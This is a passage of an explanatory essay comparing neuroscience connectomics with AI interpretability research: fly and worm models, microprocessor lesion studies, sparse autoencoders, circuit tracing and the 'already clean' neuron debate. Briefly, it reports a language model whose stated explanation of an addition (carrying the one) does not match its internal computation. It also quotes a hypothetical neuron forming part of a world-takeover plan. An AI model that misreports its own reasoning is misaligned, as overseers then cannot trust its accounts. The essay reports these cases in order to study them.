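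The experiment has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes slowed them to about a fifth of normal speed or less even when they were free to move. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and how neurons combine their inputs that could be wrong. But the mismatch is visible without the simulation, because in many directly connected pairs, one neuron consistently failed to respond to the other. After nearly forty years with the map, biologists could not use it to predict which neurons would respond to which.

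More limited models do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) models only a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. It stimulates the simulated neurons one by one and compares their responses with those Randi and colleagues measured.

### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one female fruit fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared this brain with a large part of another fly's and found that the strong connections were mostly the same in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, even between the two halves of one brain.

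Yet a very simple model of this brain has worked rather well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the same rules for every neuron. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting value when there is no input. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, depending on which chemical it probably uses. The size of the change is proportional to the number of synapses between the two. If a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The researchers took nearly all the model's numbers from earlier work and chose only one themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

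The researchers tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model at a moderate rate, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of a hundred. They then activated each of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that eleven types would lift the proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them had one.

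The model therefore got 101 of 106 predictions right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no effect" every time would have got 92 right, but doing so would have missed all fourteen types that did have an effect, and the model found ten of them. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would hold the proboscis back unless the sugar was strong. They did the same in real flies, although researchers had thought these neurons drew flies towards food with a little salt in it.

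Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding the screen of 106 types. The model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits a third. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to lift. The model also failed on Usnea, a type that seems to depend on the same sort of drifting chemicals that undermined the predictions for the worm.

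These results don't show that flies are easier to understand than worms, because the two studies asked different questions. Randi and colleagues examined the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could reach. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons would take part in a reflex that starts at a known set of sensory cells and ends at a known muscle, and they say their absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The wiring was nearly enough to answer that coarser question about a well-studied behaviour.

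For vision, the wiring map was not enough without training on a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They fixed the connections according to the map, which left 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type of neuron reacts. They set these by training the model to judge motion in film clips, much as one trains an artificial network, and used no recordings from flies. The median prediction of the ten best versions was correct for all 32 types of neuron known from experiments to prefer light getting brighter or dimmer. The model also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons, which respond to movement in particular directions. With random numbers in place of the trained ones, it still predicted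 brightness preferences well but did poorly on direction.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) argued from the connections alone, without training a model, that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. Experimenters can check this prediction.

### The same behaviour from different settings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model fifty times and got a variety of values for its unknown parameters, with similar but not identical performance on the task. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different parameter values in a circuit can produce the same behaviour.

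Neural circuits can produce similar activity even when the properties of their synapses and cells differ greatly. The best-known demonstration concerns a small cluster of neurons in a crab's stomach, where three kinds of cell fire in a repeating sequence to work the muscles that filter food. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than twenty million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Many versions produced a rhythm like the real animal's, and some of these had hardly any settings in common. A connection could be many times stronger in one version than in another because other parts of the circuit compensated.

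This means that averaging a measurement across many animals can mislead. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two connections multiply to 4. One healthy animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with the average strengths wouldn't work. Degenerate circuits can also fail differently under stress. When researchers in Marder's laboratory warmed the stomach circuits of real crabs, the rhythm continued over a wide range of temperatures and then failed in different ways in different animals, rather like the two lamp networks in the previous section.

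Degeneracy rules out explaining a circuit with a single list of correct values, but it leaves room for other explanations. In the crab circuit, two of the three kinds of cell fall silent while the third fires, and the order in which they start again depends on which recovers first. This can be true of every working version of the circuit, whatever its values. Such an explanation describes relations between the parts, and researchers can find it only by studying many circuits or simulations, rather than measuring one more precisely.

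### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that "it is no use asking for the impossible," and gave as an example the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) quote him at the start of *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, then present something quite close to what he described.

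Researchers showed film clips and moving patterns to a mouse on a treadmill while recording from about 75,000 neurons in the part of its brain that handles vision. They then removed the tissue, cut it into almost 28,000 slices over twelve days, and spent six months photographing the slices with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though so far people have checked and corrected only a subset of the neurons. One early result is that cells that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, across the layers and visual areas that the researchers compared.

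*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network trained on the same mouse's neural responses to videos. The network can also predict responses to new types of stimuli. It is useful because researchers can test any picture on it without experimenting on a mouse. But they would still need to explain how the network makes its predictions, in addition to explaining how the brain works.

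A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so this sample is well under one per cent of its brain. Mapping the rest would not by itself explain how the brain works. *In Silico*, a commentary on large brain projects, warns that a model with the right connections may still be of very limited use if it lacks the cells' ion channels, their direct electrical links and the chemicals that alter their behaviour, all of which can change what a circuit computes. Evidence from the worm and the crab supports this.

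### Copying a whole brain

Some researchers want to put all of it into a computer. The summary reproduced in *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's parts and its internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. One would have to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring, and build the model. The report itself, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reviews twenty years of work on these and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world are working directly on the goal. (Philip Shiu, of the fly model, is one of its authors, so it comes from people with a stake in the field.)

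A companion guide on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 fairly summarises the sceptics' case that, although the worm's wiring has been available for decades, there is "still no convincing digital worm". The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union put roughly a billion euros into related work from 2013. These larger efforts produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

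Money is a large part of the problem. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think a human brain will eventually be emulated, but that this is probably a few decades away.

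Neuroscientists with a working emulation of a brain could read and alter every part of it, as the makers of a trained network already can with theirs, but they would still have to find out how it worked.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the usual methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings people know completely, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The result was in effect a connectome, detailed enough for a simulation that ran real games. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". One of their inspirations was the radio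 that Lazebnik imagined his fellow biologists repairing.

Neurologists have learned a good deal from patients who lost part of the brain and an ability with it, and experimenters damage animals' brains on purpose to learn in the same way. Jonas and Kording began with a version of this method. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

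| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Each transistor belongs to a part that does a simple job, such as adding two numbers. Removing the transistor makes a game fail if the game needs that job while starting up. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might see that only *Donkey Kong* fails and wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to that game.

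The other methods gave similar results. When the researchers sorted some of the transistors by their pattern of connections, they got several "types", some of which corresponded to jobs on the chip, although all the transistors are physically alike. They also treated each switch from off to on as an impulse and looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few responded strongly, as cells in the visual part of a brain do, but none of the five they displayed was directly related to brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting how regions influence each other found some of the influences and missed others, including an obvious one. When the researchers reduced all the activity to six patterns over time, some of these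 matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them explains very little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure in the processor but do not lead to the explanation a student of electrical engineering would give, in terms of registers, adders and instructions. More data could not have helped, because they already had all of it. They asked why anyone should expect the methods to work on a brain if they fail on a simple processor.

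One objection to Jonas and Kording's study, which they discuss at some length, is that a brain is not a processor. People designed the chip, it is deterministic, and each transistor has three terminals, whereas a neuron may have thousands of inputs. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. They have a point about size and noise, but they do not deal with one other difference in this way. The program that distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Space Invaders* is in the game's memory, not in the processor, so nobody could have found it by damaging transistors. In a brain, learning alters the connections themselves, so damage to a particular place is more likely to affect a particular skill. The chip is therefore an unfairly hard case for the method of damaging parts to find out what they do.

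The researchers admit that the games were also poor tests of the chip. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play them, so the researchers could only start them up, and a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they had been able to run a program that only added numbers, damaging the chip would have shown them which part was the adder. But they argue that neuroscientists face the same problem, because almost any animal behaviour involves much of the brain.

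The experiment shows that these methods can give plausible, publishable results about a system while missing how it works, and that the results alone don't reveal the failure. It does not show that the methods always fail. Recording calcium signals and controlling neurons with light are standard techniques, and they worked very well for studying the fly's sense of direction, where researchers already had a theory to test. Jonas and Kording say nearly the same about their chip. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

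### What neuroscientists say

*Will we ever understand the brain?* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, August 2025) collects answers from twelve people, mostly laboratory neuroscientists, who were not a representative sample. Julia Harris, who works at the centre, could not see a point at which anyone could say the brain had been understood, but was "still interested in trying". Botond Roska of Basel thought that researchers might one day understand what circuits do, cell by cell, and would then have to study each cell, gene and protein. Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that "we barely understand how a single neuron computes information". Her statement is compatible with Hodgkin and Huxley's success in explaining how an impulse travels along a fibre, because she studies what happens in a neuron's branches, where the inputs arrive, and how that relates to behaviour.

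Several of the twelve were doubtful mainly because they took "understand" to mean understanding everything. Peter Dayan, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, put the chance of a complete understanding at essentially zero, and added that scientists rarely claim complete success even in particle physics. Emily Murphy, a law professor, first wanted to know what the understanding would be for. She pointed out that people understand the brain stem well enough to define death by the loss of its functions, but don't understand consciousness that well.

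They disagreed about how anyone would know that the brain had been understood. Arjun Bharioke, also in Basel, would be happy if, given a group of neurons with their connections and activity, he could make a good guess at what a particular neuron would do, and then test it. He would not count making a replica as understanding. He said that neuroscientists lack even general rules for making such predictions. The fly models suggest that they can make them for some circuits, with rules fitted to each case. Dileep George of Google DeepMind has a much stricter standard, which requires a machine with the flexibility and common sense of a person, and a detailed match between that machine and the brain's circuits.

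Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute also believes in building models, because a model that cannot work exposes the error in the theory behind it. But he thinks treating the brain as a machine for solving known tasks, as Marr did, is misleading, because brains evolved through survival, without anyone setting them tasks. If he is right, the method of Lappalainen and colleagues, which depends on choosing the right task, will be hard to extend from detecting motion to the rest of what a fly does.

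Dayan was the least worried about these limits. He said that a coarse and somewhat inaccurate model may answer most of his questions, even if it would not satisfy somebody else. He hopes that in the medium term such models will help psychiatrists make predictions and design treatments, mostly without detailed knowledge of the molecules in any particular synapse.

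## What interpretability research can and cannot explain about trained networks

Interpretability researchers have one explanation of a trained network that is comparable to Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse. The network is tiny and can only add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and four colleagues worked out from its weights how it does this. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a large language model.

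### A network that adds

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. A clock for the modulus 113 has 113 numbers, so 100 + 20 comes to 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

A person would add the numbers and take away 113 if the total was too big. The network puts them on a circle instead. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the clock face. School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the two angles combined:

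cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

From these, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(wa + wb − wc)

The score is 1 if c is right and lower if c is wrong. Totals that go past the top of the clock need no special treatment, because 370° is the same angle as 10°.

With a modulus of 5, for example, the numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. To add 3 and 4, the two identities combine these values into a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588, which belong to an angle of 144°. The scores for the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The highest score is for 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

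With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about three degrees apart, so the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using several circles. The step between consecutive numbers is a different multiple of the basic angle on each circle, so numbers close together on one are far apart on another. Only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. The network that Nanda and his colleagues studied most closely used five circles.

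Good evidence supports this account. The weights that take in each number consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines with a few particular step sizes, and a formula with five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing one of the five waves from the network's activity ruined its performance, while removing everything else did no harm and in some tests helped.

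The explanation also made sense of an effect called grokking. Early in training, the network memorises the training pairs and does very badly on the others. Much later, it rather suddenly gets the others right too. Once the researchers knew which waves to look for, they could see the circular method growing steadily inside the network long before its results on the other pairs improved.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks of similar design sometimes learn a different method for the same kind of sum. These networks find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In the example above, the midpoint of 216° and 288° lies in the direction of 252°, and doubling this gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, so the answer is again 2. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre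 of the circle and barely has a direction, so this method, unlike the first, gives a weak signal for such pairs. Small changes to a network's design could change which method it learned, and some networks used several at once. So even a nearly complete explanation of one network may be wrong about another, although both get every sum right.

### More things than units

Large models are harder to explain, partly because of their size and partly because nobody has a formula for what they do. But researchers also had trouble understanding the individual units, usually called neurons. The obvious first step is to find out what makes each neuron respond, and many respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such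 neurons are called polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network has to keep track of cats, cars and clocks. It can give each of the three its own direction in the space of the two units' values, 120° apart:

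cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
clock = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit measures how much "car" there is in the layer's activity by multiplying the activity by the car direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only a cat is present, the reading for "cat" is 1, while the readings for "car" and "clock" are both −0.5, which the later units turn into zero. Two units can therefore represent three features without confusion, provided that only one feature is present at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and both readings drop to 0.5. If all three appear, the activity is (0, 0) and the network detects none of them. This method works well when the features seldom occur together, as is true of most things in the world. But anyone who studies the first unit by itself will find that a cat raises its activity, while a car or a clock lowers it.

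*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with two units and two features could represent a cat as (0.7, 0.7) and a car as (0.7, −0.7). Both units would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own unit. The layer has only as many features as units, and the features are easy to read along the right directions.

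### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions, researchers train another network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activity x of one layer, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and turns it into a much longer list h, from which it has to rebuild x. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|x − x′|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

Here x′ is the rebuilt activity, so the first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second term penalises every entry of h that is above zero, with a strength λ that the researchers choose. The way to minimise the total penalty is to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few entries and leave the rest at zero. Each entry may then stand for something a person can recognise.

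In May 2024 Anthropic applied this to Claude Sonnet, a model in public use. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), the researchers found millions of features, including ones for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium and immunology. Features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers could change Claude's answers by turning features up or down, so at least some of the features affected what the model did. But they had no estimate of the total number of features, and said that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had.

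The autoencoder also fails to rebuild part of the network's activity. In the same year, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with the rebuilt version, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The lost performance depended on the activity that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, which nobody could interpret. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic, as suggesting that a large part of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

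Confidence in the method then fell. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature which seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no religious connection. Autoencoders also produce features that look readable even when the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing. In March 2025 Nanda's team, by then at Google DeepMind, reported that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and made autoencoder research a lower priority. The features had been useful for exploring a model, but a list of them still falls short of explaining how the model works.

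### Tracing single answers

In March 2025, Anthropic published its next method, which was meant to show how features lead to one another. The researchers trained a set of readable features to imitate the layers of units inside a language model, including their effects on later layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use this imitation. A full replacement model runs on the imitation alone, while a local one also corrects the imitation's errors on a given prompt, so that its output matches the original model's.

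The researchers used local replacements and held fixed the model's attention, the part that determines which earlier words influence which later ones. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a number, and researchers can diagram all the effects that lead to one answer. The diagrams are enormous until someone removes weak connections and groups similar features.

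The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin came from one of these diagrams. To test it, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another computed its last digit, but the model's own explanation described carrying the one.

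Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the method, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often work out what they will say several words ahead, although they produce one word at a time. In the best-known example, a model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, it activated a feature for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line ended in "habit".

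Experiments support these explanations of how a large model produced particular answers. But the researchers estimated that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. Because they chose the prompts, this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's overall behaviour the method can explain. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours to analyse. The method also holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the interesting part. Nanda and his colleagues could explain their network's answer to any sum it might be given, whereas a circuit diagram explains one answer to one prompt, and researchers have to show separately that it applies to others.

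A more recent Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), is about the organisation of the whole model. The term "global workspace" comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who thought of the conscious mind as something like a noticeboard that has room for only a little information at a time but that many specialised processes can read. According to the paper's title, the representations that a language model can put into words form such a workspace. This could be true even if nobody knew the steps by which a particular item gets into it.

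### "Already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that much of this effort had started from a mistake he had helped to make. In 2020, he, Olah and other colleagues described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

Cammarata now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V in common.

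Cammarata's evidence goes beyond one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which many people took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons when they run short of them, the smallest versions should have done this most. He found instead that their neurons stood for broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a bigger network had several for particular kinds.

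He thinks that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic developed gradually, with each new response growing out of an earlier one. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The combination would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but each step was small. In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The characters turned out to encode words containing "pr", and the Bengali, in the extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, also translated into words containing "pr".

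These interpretations are good work, but a clever enough researcher can find a theme in almost anything. Hyperdimensional gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example shows that a sensible category can look like a jumble, but it could equally show how easily people find a category once they have decided there must be one. An explanation of a neuron therefore needs to predict how the neuron will respond to text that the explanation's author has not yet seen.

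#### Three percentages

The most widely repeated figures are for language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. Hindustan Times reports that he also found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. His 2023 project at OpenAI had counted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons as readable.

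It would be easy to conclude that readability had gone from 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent in three years. Mowshowitz, who likes the essay, says that there was no such "apples-to-apples jump". The three figures differ in nearly every respect that matters:

| Figure | Model | What the researchers counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A description written by GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activity well |
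| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning, as judged with modern AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the closest to a fair comparison, but they come from different tests. In 2023, a neuron qualified if GPT-4, given only a written description of the neuron, could predict its activity word by word with a score of at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A neuron with one perfectly clear meaning could fail because GPT-4 had described it badly. In 2026, a neuron qualified if the things that activate it belong together, even if the description would be little use for predicting its exact activity. Sample size is a lesser concern, since chance alone would shift a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way. Some of the improvement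 is surely real, because the tools for writing descriptions are much better, but nobody can tell how much from these numbers.

Cammarata says some of this himself in a long note. He explains that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak a response one includes and on what one counts as a single subject. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one reader might count all of these as one subject while another counts three. He would have preferred to leave the figure out, but early readers felt lost without a number. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the count preliminary.

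#### The objections

Nanda told MIT Technology Review that the work was interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, as IBTimes UK also reports. He objects to the loose standard for a single meaning and also worries that the explanations are incomplete. His deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times is a neuron that recognises pointed objects. It might have a clear meaning and still be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. The concern is serious because the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and describing each neuron separately doesn't explain what any pair does together.

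*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

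Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neurons that somebody can describe, while Hilton's 0.01 per cent is the share of the whole model's workings that is understood, so they could both be right. Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor in which the function of every transistor was known, but this knowledge did not explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He expects understanding to speed up as it accumulates, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, as in a crossword. That is possible, but nobody has completed such an explanation of a modern language model.

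There is also older evidence against the strongest version of his claim. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of that same image network. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors, filling gaps in the set that researchers had found by looking at neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. So looking at individual neurons had not revealed everything in the network on which Cammarata based much of his case.

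#### The measurements that followed

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, came out on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its units into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each piece of text. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active expert neurons to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then sorted each neuron's strong responses into roles, based on what caused them and how later parts of the network used them. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

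Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is easier than distinguishing them from other passages on a similar subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and used the description to supply its strong activity instead, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore captured most of what the neurons did when strongly active, but they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

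Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view by asking what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron fires on unrelated inputs but has a simple effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons are related to the fact.

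The number of neurons involved may be the harder problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short, unreviewed study, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study also calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons in the model Goodfire tested, rather than 7.8 per cent, if you include a group of always-on units that Goodfire left alone.

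Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a short, accurate description, an account of how the model chose a single word would need 286,000 entries, plus a description of how the neurons interact. Lillicrap and Kording would not call this understanding, since the account is hardly shorter than the thing it describes. A shorter account might well exist, because the 2.9 per cent budget is strict and many of the neurons may make only a tiny difference, but somebody would still have to find it. All the models in these studies are open, and testingthewaters (2026) observes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether the results hold for models whose designs companies keep secret.

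### Several explanations for one network

Everything so far assumes there is a right explanation to find. Maxime Méloux and colleagues questioned this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using the statistical idea of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could in principle single it out from its rivals. They trained very small networks on logical tasks, where they could list and test all the possible explanations. Many different circuits inside one network reproduced its behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states.

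The staircase lamp shows how this can happen. In the first lamp network, unit A is on if at least one switch is up, unit B is on if both are, and the lamp is on when A is on and B is off. An engineer might say that the network applies the rule "at least one, but not both". Her colleague might say that it counts the switches that are up, since A + B equals that number, and turns the lamp on when the count is one. Both accounts give the right answer for every position of the switches and agree with the value of every unit in the network.

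An experiment could distinguish the two accounts. If you force A off and B on, A + B is 1, so the colleague should expect the lamp to come on. It stays off, as the engineer's rule predicts. But the network never gets into this state by itself, because both switches cannot be up unless at least one is. The colleague could fairly reply that her account describes the network in normal use, and that forcing the units breaks the counter. This disagreement is harmless in a network of three units, but researchers studying one with billions of weights may not know that there is a rival account to test.

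Sparse autoencoders have a version of the same problem, because the features they find depend partly on the network and partly on how many features the researchers allow. For example, a layer might represent a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1), and a picture of both as (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features, "cat" and "dog", rebuilds all three pictures exactly, with a penalty of 2 for the picture of both animals. If it has a third feature, "cat with dog", pointing halfway between the others, it can rebuild that picture from this feature alone at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The larger autoencoder will therefore learn a feature for cats with dogs, whether or not the network has any special use for the combination.

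For this reason Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, regard such features as underdetermined when treated as mechanisms. They want researchers to treat even the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis. They also warn against two shortcuts that neuroscientists know well. The first is to conclude that a network relies on a fact because researchers can read it from the network's activity, when the information may be present but unused. The second is to infer a part's job from what happens when it is damaged, since behaviour may change for unrelated reasons. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song comes back. In language models, later components can partly compensate for one that researchers have removed,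 by an amount that varies with the input.

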